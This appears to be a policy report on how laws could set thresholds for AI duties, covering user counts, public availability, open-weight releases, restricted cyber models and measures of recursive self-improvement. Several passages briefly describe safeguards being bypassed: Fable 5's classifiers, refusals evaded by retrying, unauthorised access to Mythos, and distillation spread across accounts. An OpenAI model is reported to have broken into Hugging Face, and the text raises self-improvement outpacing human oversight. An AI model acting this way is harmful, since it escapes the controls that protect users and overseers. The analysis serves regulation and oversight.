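A legislature could set a much lower limit for internal use, but that limit would also cover a great deal of ordinary work. The agents' assumed output is 43 billion tokens a day. A company that used AI to check its own software around the clock could produce as much if the software were large enough. A token count does not show whether the AI was running routine software checks, researching an open mathematical problem, or designing a new AI model.

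### User thresholds in three legal texts

Three legal texts, one of them a draft, set thresholds for the number of users an AI system or online service reaches, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Ball's draft statute | EU AI Act, Annex XIII | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 25 million people in the US | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | 45 million recipients in the EU |
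| Averaging period | 12 months | None | Six months |
| What the count covers | A developer and its affiliates | A model | A service |
| Effect of reaching it | Developer must publish a behavior specification if minors may use its products | Presumption of high market impact, one factor in designating a model | Commission designates the service, which brings extra duties |

In *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, Dean Ball (2025), a former White House adviser on AI, gives the most precise definition of a user: each distinct person in the United States who starts at least one "authenticated session or API call" in a calendar month. The developer has to add together the users of "substantially similar offerings" and those of its affiliates. An affiliate can be any company in which the developer owns 25% of the voting interests, so moving users to a subsidiary would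 not lower the developer's count.

A developer that reaches 25 million users must publish a Model Behavior Specification if minors may foreseeably use its products. This document describes how the AI system is meant to behave, including which rules it must never break and whose instructions it should follow when they conflict. Developers of language models designed primarily for children must publish one regardless of size.

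For catastrophic risk, Ball uses a test based on spending. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years must publish a safety framework, however few users it has. Using separate tests makes sense because the harm a chatbot does to teenagers through its manner or advice grows with the number of teenagers who use it, while a catastrophe might need only one user or none.

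The twelve-month average prevents a single viral month from triggering the duty, but it also delays publication. Suppose a new service has 50 million American users from its first month. If the months before launch count as zero, the average reaches 25 million after six months. The developer then has 120 days to publish, so the specification could appear ten months after launch.

Ball's definition also leaves unclear how to count people who use a model through another company's product. If a bank builds a model into its app and five million customers use it, the developer's count could rise by five million or only by the few programmers who set up the connection. The definition also seems to exclude people who use a chatbot without logging in. The draft would let the US Federal Trade Commission prescribe how to measure users, and the agency would need to do so early.

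Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act, which lists the factors for designating a model as posing systemic risk, sets a much lower threshold, with a weaker legal effect. It presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Reaching that threshold does not automatically classify the model as posing systemic risk, because the Commission must still decide that its capabilities or impact match those of the models that qualify through high-impact capabilities. The annex gives no figure for registered end users.

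Critics of compute thresholds argue that misinformation, bias and privacy violations can come from general-purpose models of any size, as Lenhart, Adams and colleagues explain in a collection of AI definitions from the policy programme Aspen Digital. The number of people a model reaches is probably a better guide to these harms than the amount of computing used to train it.

The number of business users is a crude measure of reach, because a two-person design studio counts as much as a carmaker with 200,000 employees. "Made available" also seems to cover a business that registered and never used the model. When businesses buy access through a cloud company, the model's provider may not have the cloud company's customer list.

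### How to count: the Zalando case

The Digital Services Act's threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population. Services publish their own average number of monthly users, or "active recipients". Anyone who sees content that others have posted on an online platform is a recipient, whether or not they have an account or buy anything.

Since 2023, Zalando, a fashion retailer based in Berlin, has disputed the Commission's count of more than 83 million users for its site. Zalando sells its own stock there and also lets other sellers use the site through its Partner Programme. It argued for a count of about 30 million, because the Act's rules for platforms apply only to content from outside sellers. It based the lower figure on the value of sales under the Partner Programme.

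In *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), the General Court of the European Union agreed with Zalando that its own retail business was not a platform, but held that the Commission could count all 83 million visitors as having seen information from outside sellers. Zalando could not tell which visitors had actually seen it. When Zalando and an outside seller both sold the same item, it had a single product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as size.

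Sales were a weak basis for Zalando's estimate, because a person who looks at a partner's shoes and buys nothing has still seen the partner's information. Zalando's complaint about inconsistent counting is fairer. When the case began, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Zalando's chief executive, Robert Gentz, said the Commission had designated Zalando by its visitors and other companies by their users. Two services of the same size could fall on different sides of a threshold if one counts everyone who opens a page and the other counts only people who log in. The court nevertheless rejected Zalando's argument that the rules violated equal treatment.

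The ruling was the first on several challenges to such designations, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025). Amazon is among the other challengers. The ruling is not final, because Zalando appealed to the EU's highest court on 13 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union* lists the case as under appeal.

If the ruling stands, it gives companies a strong reason to keep good records, because a company that cannot separate the users who count toward the threshold from those who don't may have to count them all. The same principle would suit AI services. If a chatbot had 60 million users in the EU and half of them used it to search the web, an operator with reliable logs could declare 30 million search users and stay below the threshold. If the operator lacked such logs, the Commission could reasonably count all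 60 million.

### ChatGPT's position under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, alongside the platforms Reddit and Roblox. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, users' mental well-being and elections.

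The declared figures were 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Roblox was less than 4% above the threshold, so slightly stricter removal of duplicate accounts might have put it below.

ChatGPT's margin was never so narrow, because the service grew too fast. OpenAI declared 11.2 million users of ChatGPT's search feature for one six-month period and 41.3 million for the next, which ended in March 2025, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land. The average for the six months to September 2025 was 120.4 million. The Commission's designation came eleven months after that period ended, and the extra duties begin four months after the designation. A fifteen-month gap may be tolerable for a shop whose customer numbers change slowly,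 but ChatGPT's count rose by more than half over the year to September 2026, to 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

The 185.6 million figure covers only people who used ChatGPT to search the web. Many conversations involve no search, so ChatGPT's total number of users in the EU must be higher. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) call the search users "only a slice" of the total and consider whether the designation also applies to ordinary chat. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but Snapchat's designation covers its social network and not its messaging, which suggests that ordinary chat might fall outside ChatGPT's designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case that chat is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway.

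The argument seems right for risks that carry over between the two functions, since the same model writes the answer whether or not it has searched. It is less convincing for a long private conversation without a web search. A teenager who talks to ChatGPT about self-harm for three hours may not have used the designated search function, even though OpenAI must assess risks to mental well-being. Meeting the threshold shows that ChatGPT is very large, but not how much of it the duties cover.

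AI agents will make user counts harder to interpret. One of the Act's recitals lets services exclude automated users such as bots if they can do so without extra tracking of individuals. This made sense when bots mostly inflated a site's traffic. If people increasingly use agents to search on their behalf, a service could handle several times as many requests while its declared number of users stayed the same.

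### Ways to stay under a volume limit

A company could stay under a user threshold by splitting its product. If the threshold is 25 million users, a developer with 40 million could offer the same model as two apps with 20 million users each. Ball's draft prevents obvious splits by counting "substantially similar" products together, but it is debatable which products qualify. A homework tutor and a companion app look very different to their users even if both run on the same model. If the law addresses flaws in the model, their users should be counted together because both apps share those flaws. There is more reason to count them separately if the law addresses how a product treats children.

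A limit that applies to each model separately gives developers an incentive to replace models before they reach it. For example, if a duty begins once a model has given 100 billion responses, a model that gives a billion a day would reach the limit on day 100, and a developer that replaced it every 90 days would never be subject to the duty. Some developers might avoid the duty unintentionally, because they release new models so often. Google released Gemini 4 Argon only 15 days before it announced Carbon. A drafter could avoid the problem by counting responses for the service as a whole, or by carrying a model's total over to its replacement.

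A token limit would also encourage developers to cut hidden reasoning, which the model may use partly to check its answer or consider whether a request is dangerous. A developer that removed those checks would lower its token count but might also increase its rate of harmful outputs. This alone is a good reason to count responses or users instead of tokens for public services.

Developers could also lower their counts by moving customers to self-hosting, in which a customer runs a copy of the model on its own machines. If one bank accounted for 30% of a developer's tokens, giving the bank a copy would cut the developer's count by 30%, even though the bank's staff would get the same answers as before. General rules against avoidance might cover a transfer made only to escape a threshold, but many customers have genuine reasons for self-hosting, such as keeping financial data on their own computers.

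Self-hosting can increase the risk as well as hide it, because the developer may no longer be able to spot misuse or withdraw a faulty model. A law could require each self-hosting customer to report its totals to the developer, who would add them to its own. This is practical for a few hundred corporate customers under contract, but not for open-weight models, because nobody can count their outputs.

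## Availability to the public: services and model weights

A test of public availability can cover open-weight models because it depends on who can use a model, not on how much they use it. But the public can get access to a model in two ways, which carry very different risks. A developer can offer a service, such as a chatbot or an API, in which users send requests to a model running on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. Or the developer can release the weights, which lets users download the model and run it themselves.

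A company that offers a model as a service can log requests, refuse some of them, ban users or switch the model off. If it releases the weights, it has none of these controls over copies on other people's computers. Anyone with the weights can duplicate them, retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and pass the altered version on. A statute that uses a single phrase such as "available to the public" for both services and released weights gives an irreversible release the same legal effect as a service the developer can withdraw.

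### Four distribution modes

Ball's draft statute, which also contains the 25-million-user threshold, distinguishes four "distribution modes". The definitions in the second column below come from the draft, and the answers in the last two columns follow from how each mode works.

| Distribution mode | What users get | Can the developer see how people use it? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
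| Hosted inference | Answers from a model that runs elsewhere, through an API or a user interface | Yes | Yes |
| On-device distribution | A copy inside a phone, laptop or other product | Only if the device reports back | Partly, through software updates |
| Open-weights release | Downloadable parameters | No | No |
| Open-source release | Downloadable parameters, code and training data, under a recognised open-source licence | No | No |

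On-device distribution is the hardest to classify. A phone's owner may never see the weights of the model on it, and the developer can replace the model with an update. But the weights are stored on the owner's phone, and a skilled person may be able to extract them. If someone posted an extracted copy on a public website, the product would become an open-weights release. A cautious drafter would treat on-device distribution as a release of weights unless the developer could show that extraction was impractical.

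The difference between open weights and open source matters more for outside scrutiny than for misuse. The weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. But an open-weight release can leave the model's training data and development history opaque, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains.

Ball's draft uses the distribution modes in lawsuits about harm from AI, rather than to trigger duties. A court would consider the mode and whether anyone had "material control" of the system, meaning both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or change it in the setting where the harm occurred. A developer normally has this control over a hosted chatbot, but not over a downloaded model that a criminal strips of its safeguards and uses to attack a hospital. A developer could therefore weaken a later claim against it by giving up control at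 the start. However, the draft creates no presumption either way, so a court could still find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

### When access to a service is general

The existing definitions of deployment do not require public access. In the American texts, one outside customer is enough. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) list nine ways of placing a model on the market, including copying it onto a customer's own machines. The list also includes some internal use, so the Commission takes the broader view in the dispute over recital 97. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

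A test of public availability is narrower and needs a definition of general access. One workable definition treats access as general when anyone who meets conditions fixed in advance can get it, without the developer judging them individually. Free sign-up clearly qualifies, and so does a paid API, because criminals can pay the price as well as honest customers can.

A waiting list delays access but keeps it general if the developer admits people in the order they applied. If the developer instead picks applicants by what they intend to do, access is selective, at least until the developer starts accepting nearly everyone.

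A service that asks for a passport and admits every passport holder is open to the public, although the identity check may deter misuse by making users traceable. Similarly, the Commission accepts that the developer of an open-source model can verify users and still offer free access, as long as the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Checks on an applicant's employer, purpose and security practices are different because the developer can use them to reject people it considers unsuitable.

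A service open to everyone in one country is public in that country, and a national law can treat it as public. Limits based on nationality are much harder to apply. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its two newest models. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The location of the machines is also a poor guide to whether a service is public. When Amazon's cloud business offered a restricted Anthropic model in April, it ran the model only in its Northern Virginia region, but it kept the public out by limiting access to a list of approved organisations (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

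### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

That restricted model was Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose system that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

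On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on a single newer model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen its traffic, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that they flag as related to hacking, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners, is the same model without the hacking safeguards.

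A public-availability test would cover Fable 5 but miss both Mythos releases, even though Anthropic says Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. In the company's tests of offensive hacking, Fable 5 made no progress because the classifiers blocked it, though the tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how well the restrictions work. Suppose that 200 vetted organisations each have a one in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker use Mythos 5. The expected number of attackers with the full hacking ability is then 0.2. If Fable 5 has 100 million users, one in 100,000 is malicious, and one in 5,000 of those gets past the classifiers, the expected number is also 0.2. These figures are invented, but they show how a small release without safeguards can be as dangerous as a huge one with them. A regulator would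 need evidence about the vetting for Mythos 5 and the classifiers for Fable 5.

Vetting customers also does not reduce the risk that the model itself misbehaves. Anthropic expected Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be about equally well aligned because they share the same underlying model. A trustworthy security team at a bank could still give Mythos 5 access to a network, and the model could then do something there that nobody had asked for.

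The American third-party definition handles this case better. The Glasswing partners were outside organisations using the model to secure their own software, so the evaluation exemption would probably not apply and Mythos Preview would count as deployed. It therefore makes more sense to impose extra duties on publicly available models, such as protecting minors or monitoring for misuse by strangers, than to require safety testing only for those models.

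The June suspension shows how much control a developer keeps over a service. The government acted three days after the launch, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, neither the suspension nor the new classifier would have had much effect.

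Restricted releases are no longer unusual. DW reported that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went first to trusted cyber defenders. A law based only on public access would not have covered the initial release of some of the year's most capable models.

### Why releasing weights can be a trigger in itself

A regulator can wait for evidence from a service's use and then order a change, but it cannot do the same once a model's weights are released. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers who publish weights permanently lose the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

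Suppose that criminals use a model for two serious attacks a month and that the developer discovers this after one month. If the model is offered as a service, the developer can block the use, and the total is two attacks. If the weights are public and the criminals keep running them for three years, the total is 72. That figure exaggerates the effect of the release, since the attackers might soon have found another tool. If someone else would have published an equally capable model six months later, the release is responsible for about 12 attacks.

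Output volume does not help determine when a duty to test a model should begin. On the day of release, nobody outside the company has used the weights, so the volume is zero, and by the time it is large, the duty comes too late. Download counts are little better, because a cloud company can serve a million customers from one download, while another download may never be used.

Current open-weight models offer little resistance to misuse, even before anyone modifies them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it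 didn’t*).

Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a newer version of the Z.ai model, to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they succeeded for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and that the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

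### The NTIA's marginal-risk test and the shrinking runway

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided to wait. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in its *Recommendations* that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed.

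The government would consider intervening when the marginal risks of openly available weights substantially outweighed their marginal benefits. Marginal risk is the extra danger these weights create beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. For example, a model adds little marginal risk if it repeats dangerous instructions that a search engine can already supply. Anthropic used the same reasoning to defend Fable 5 in June, when it compared what the bypass revealed with what weaker models could already do.

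The NTIA saw a range of options if intervention was justified. The strictest was a ban on public distribution in any form, including through an API. A milder option would allow public use of a hosted model but not the release of its weights. Others were access for selected researchers, duties on websites that host weights, and measures aimed at the harm itself, such as controls on dangerous physical materials.

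The NTIA also asked the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions work best before an open model has the ability, so the runway is roughly how long regulators have to decide whether to impose them.

AISI is one of several groups that have since measured the lag. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps across a corporate network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on the short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the long ones. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI regards the longer simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

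Epoch AI's estimates are similar. It found that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, and in October it estimated a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. The general lag was about three months a year earlier, so open models have not been steadily catching up.

Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July, scored near the top of general benchmarks, but a joint British and American evaluation placed it well below other frontier models in hacking (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*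 (2026)).

With a lag of seven months, open models would match Mythos Preview in about November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. But American rulemaking is slow, so a regulator that starts drafting rules when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability may well finish after the weights of a similar model are public. The thresholds and the power to act on them need to exist beforehand, as the NTIA recommended.

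### Exemptions for open models in the United States and Europe

American policy in 2026 has moved towards exempting open models. In August the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would not cover lower-cost open models. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption is for open-weight models made by US companies. The White House had not published the scheme by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check the wording.

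Part of the NTIA's reasoning supports such an exemption. The agency wanted closed models tested because they indicate what open models will be able to do later, and a review of the strongest closed models provides that warning. But it also wanted criteria for deciding which models to test before their weights became widely available, and a blanket exemption would rule that out. The exemption does little harm while American open models trail closed ones, but it would be a serious gap if a US company published the weights of a frontier model.

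The EU's AI Act has a narrower exemption. Under *Article 53*, providers of models released under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Such providers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that open release supports research and growth, and that the published weights and information already give outsiders much of what the documentation would contain.

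To qualify, a provider must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, and publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines exclude research-only licences and licences that require separate permission above a certain number of monthly users. They also exclude providers that offer the model only on their own website and earn money there from advertising. They allow licences to contain proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

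The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. Providers of all open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing weights does not necessarily reveal that data.

This division is sensible for paperwork, but the way the Act identifies systemic risk is a weakness. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends and well before release. Below that threshold, the Commission has to designate the model. If it does so after seeing what a published model can do, the provider becomes responsible for reducing risks from copies it can no longer reach. As training becomes more efficient, more of the capable open models will fall below the threshold.

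### Scrutiny before release, and the case for openness

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making access to the American market conditional on safety tests for every model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The argument for applying this to weights is that the developer controls every copy only until publication, and a test costs far less than trying to contain a dangerous model afterwards.

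Open models help outside researchers, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires direct access to the weights. Open models also let a hospital or a bank keep its data on its own machines, and give users a version that no provider can change or discontinue. A test before release would delay these benefits but remove them only for models that failed.

Competition is the most contested point. Nearly 200 startups told the Trump administration that small developers depend on Chinese open-weight models because they cannot afford the leading closed ones, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors (Tom's Hardware). These objections are strong against a ban but weaker against testing, because a startup can keep using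 a cheap open model that passes.

Testing could still hurt small developers who publish models. A rule that covered every altered version of an open model would affect thousands of hobbyists and researchers. The Commission's guidelines offer a way to limit this, since someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's computing. This threshold works well for ordinary customisation but poorly for the removal of safeguards, which can greatly change the risk with very little computing.

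Dean Ball, who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this. Developers of open models have other sources of income. Moonshot, for example, can keep selling subscriptions and API access after publishing its weights. Ball's point also concerns the speed of investment, and people who think AI is advancing too fast could count it in favour of open weights.

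It is harder to settle whether open models help defenders as much as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but Delangue's example is evidence that open models can help companies with skilled engineers defend themselves. It also suggests giving defenders access to a capable model before anyone publishes the weights.

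The most serious practical objection is that a national rule binds only some developers. If American companies had to test their weights and Chinese companies did not, users could download the Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reports that a ban on models people can already download would be nearly impossible to enforce. But a government can regulate the companies that host them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such an order would affect most commercial use, but it would not stop a criminal from running a private copy.

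As a compromise based on marginal risk, a law could require tests only for weights that would exceed the best open model already available in some dangerous ability, such as hacking. Most small releases would be exempt, and American developers would not face tests for abilities that a foreign model had already made public. But if each release were only slightly better than the last, none would look important on its own, even if the total change over two years was enormous. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline as well would show that total change.

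### Theft, leaks and copied abilities

A trigger based on the decision to release a model does not cover access that nobody decided to grant. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that one member was a third-party contractor, which helped the group get in. The group had been using the model regularly by the time Bloomberg's report appeared later that month.

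Only access to the model leaked, not the weights, so Anthropic could in principle close the accounts and examine the logs. Stolen weights would be far worse, because the thief could run the model without limits and publish it at any time. A government that stole the weights would more likely keep them secret. The model would then be outside the developer's control but not available to the public, so no test of public availability would detect the change.

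Duties for this case have to begin while the weights are still inside the company. Ball's draft would require the biggest spenders on AI research to describe how they secure unreleased weights, and would count unauthorised access to them as a critical safety incident even if no harm follows. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Both approaches apply regardless of how many people have access to the model.

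Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing anything from the developer's servers, by training a smaller model on its answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and it warns that the resulting models could come close to the frontier and lack Claude's safeguards. A developer that offers only a service may therefore contribute to someone else's open-weight release. Fable 5 has classifiers to detect such attempts, but someone could spread the requests across many accounts to avoid detection. A law on public services could reasonably require developers to monitor for distillation, as long as ordinary customers who collect a model's answers are not treated as suspects.

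### Ways around a public-access test

The easiest way to avoid a public-access test is nominal gating, where a developer asks every visitor to fill in a form, approves them automatically, and describes the service as restricted. To prevent this, a drafter could base the test on what the developer checks and whether it has evidence for each approval. A service whose forms nobody reads would then count as publicly available, whatever its approval rate. A threshold based on the approval rate, say 95%, would work less well, because an honest programme for hospital security teams might also exceed it if few others applied.

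A "preview" can also become a permanent service. Access to Anthropic's Mythos models grew from about 50 organisations in April to roughly 200 in June. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply through standing verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the price of output had fallen from $125 to $40 per million tokens. Anthropic still vets applicants, so the gating is more than nominal. But access widened in stages, none of which was a general release, so a law could require a new assessment after a set period, such as six months, or whenever the number of organisations with access doubles.

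Products built on a restricted model are another difficulty, because customers may benefit from the model without sending it requests directly. Mythos 5.2, for example, also runs Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product. If a law counts only direct access, a developer could offer the same abilities to the public through a series of specialised tools. But counting every product that uses the model would make Mythos public if a bank used it to check its payment app. The sensible test is whether customers can direct the model to tasks of their own choosing.

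A developer might instead let another company release its model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's website is still the provider. It is harder to assign responsibility when a partner has a copy of the weights and publishes them, because the developer can argue that it released nothing. A statute could make the developer responsible for any publication that it authorised or could reasonably have foreseen, and the contract between the two companies would usually show which applied.

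A developer can exploit territorial limits by releasing a model through another country. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a firm in Singapore, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the app does, and the American developer is its provider. If the developer's terms clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU, however, the Singaporean firm becomes the provider. That firm may be unable to perform a provider's duties because it has no access to the training records it needs.

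A territorial exclusion is even weaker for open weights. A licence can forbid use in Europe, but people there can still download the weights from a public website, and the developer has no way to find out who ignored the licence. A regulator could reasonably disregard the exclusion unless the developer also took practical steps to enforce it, such as blocking downloads from European IP addresses. Even those steps would stop working once someone outside Europe posted a copy elsewhere.

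## Recursive self-improvement: what it means and how it could be measured

User counts and tests of public access miss an AI system that a company uses only to design its next system, so a law meant to cover self-improvement needs a separate test.

Recursive self-improvement has no settled definition. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* defines it as the automation of AI research using AI agents. Other definitions describe a loop in which each improved system helps more with building the next. A company could automate its research and progress no faster than before if good ideas became harder to find. It could also progress much faster while people still chose every project.

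### Four stages

At first, researchers decide what to try, and AI writes the software. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) judges in *Import AI 455* that this is already enough to automate "a major component of AI R&D", because AI increasingly writes the tests and checks the code too.

In the second stage, AI runs experiments. A researcher asks whether a change to the training method helps, and an agent launches the training runs, reads the results and decides what to run next. How useful this is depends on how long an agent can work without going wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Clark reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by spring 2026.

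In the third stage, AI does most of the research, including choosing the questions and judging the answers, while people set goals and review the main results. In the last stage, each generation of AI builds the next with little human involvement, and the people who nominally approve the work can no longer follow it quickly enough to object.

A company can be in several stages at once. An agent might handle nearly all of its data cleaning but contribute almost nothing to its choice of research direction. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A law that refers to a company's stage would need to specify which tasks count.

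The most serious fears concern a self-improvement loop that runs with little human involvement, but progress could accelerate long before that happens. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the capability of the best AI system and t be time. A simple model of self-improvement is:

dA/dt = cA^φ

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant c represents everything else that research depends on, such as staff, chips and money. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly capability affects the speed of progress. If φ is 0, better AI doesn't speed up progress, and capability rises by the same amount every year.

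Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^(φ−1). If φ is 1, AI contributes to its own improvement, but capability grows exponentially at a constant rate. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls over time, because improvements become harder to find and better AI doesn't fully make up for the added difficulty. The growth rate rises only if φ is above 1.

In all three cases in the table, capability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year if sustained.

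| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability after one year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Years until capability reaches 4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Years until capability reaches 16 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Growth rate at that point, compared with the start | One quarter | The same | Four times |

If φ is 1.5, the formula gives infinite capability after 2.9 years. That can't happen, because chips, electricity or time for experiments would run short first, which would lower c or φ.

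A regulator cannot observe φ directly. After one year the three cases differ by only about a quarter, and by the time they differ greatly, the fastest is nearly out of control. Capability also has no natural unit, so φ depends on the measure chosen. Suppose every ten points on a capability index correspond to a threefold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). If effective compute grows exponentially, φ is 1 when A is effective compute and 0 when A is the index, because the index rises in a straight line.

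The other difficulty is that c keeps changing. If a company doubles c by buying chips and hiring staff, its growth rate doubles at once, whatever φ is. An outsider who saw only the faster growth could easily mistake it for the effect of a feedback loop. Economists have built more detailed models, including one for working out whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss in METR's *Notes*. But a more detailed model usually has more quantities to estimate, and most of the data are inside the companies.

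### Four kinds of legal trigger

Since φ is out of reach, a law has to use something else as its trigger. There are four main candidates.

| Trigger | Possible wording | What a regulator must check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | The company uses AI for AI R&D | Whether staff or agents do such work | Covers almost every AI developer |
| Capability | A model passes a set research test | The test and its results | AI may speed up research without passing |
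| Effect | Progress is at least twice as fast as before | Years of internal results, and what caused the change | Evidence arrives late and has several explanations |
| Resources | More than a set share of compute goes to AI-run research | Records of what the chips were doing | Does not show what the research achieves |

An activity test is the easiest to apply, because few developers would deny that they use AI to write code. Drafters could narrow the test, for instance to cover only agents that start training runs without a person approving each one.

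A resource test, the idea behind the compute cap in California's SB 27, measures the scale of AI-run research. Its result depends heavily on whether the law uses a share of a company's computing or an absolute amount. A company that gives 5% of its million chips to AI-run research uses 50,000 chips, while a startup that gives 80% of its thousand chips uses 800. A drafter also has to decide whether to count the experiments an agent starts or only the computing that runs the agent. An agent could use very little computing to plan a training run that needs a thousand times more.

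Lawmakers face a dilemma over timing. A broad activity test would already apply to every leading laboratory, so it could not separate a dangerous new situation from ordinary programming. A test for a closed loop would make that distinction, but possibly too late to matter. In the model with φ above 1, the time left before the formula reaches infinity is:

time left = 1 / ((φ − 1) × current growth rate)

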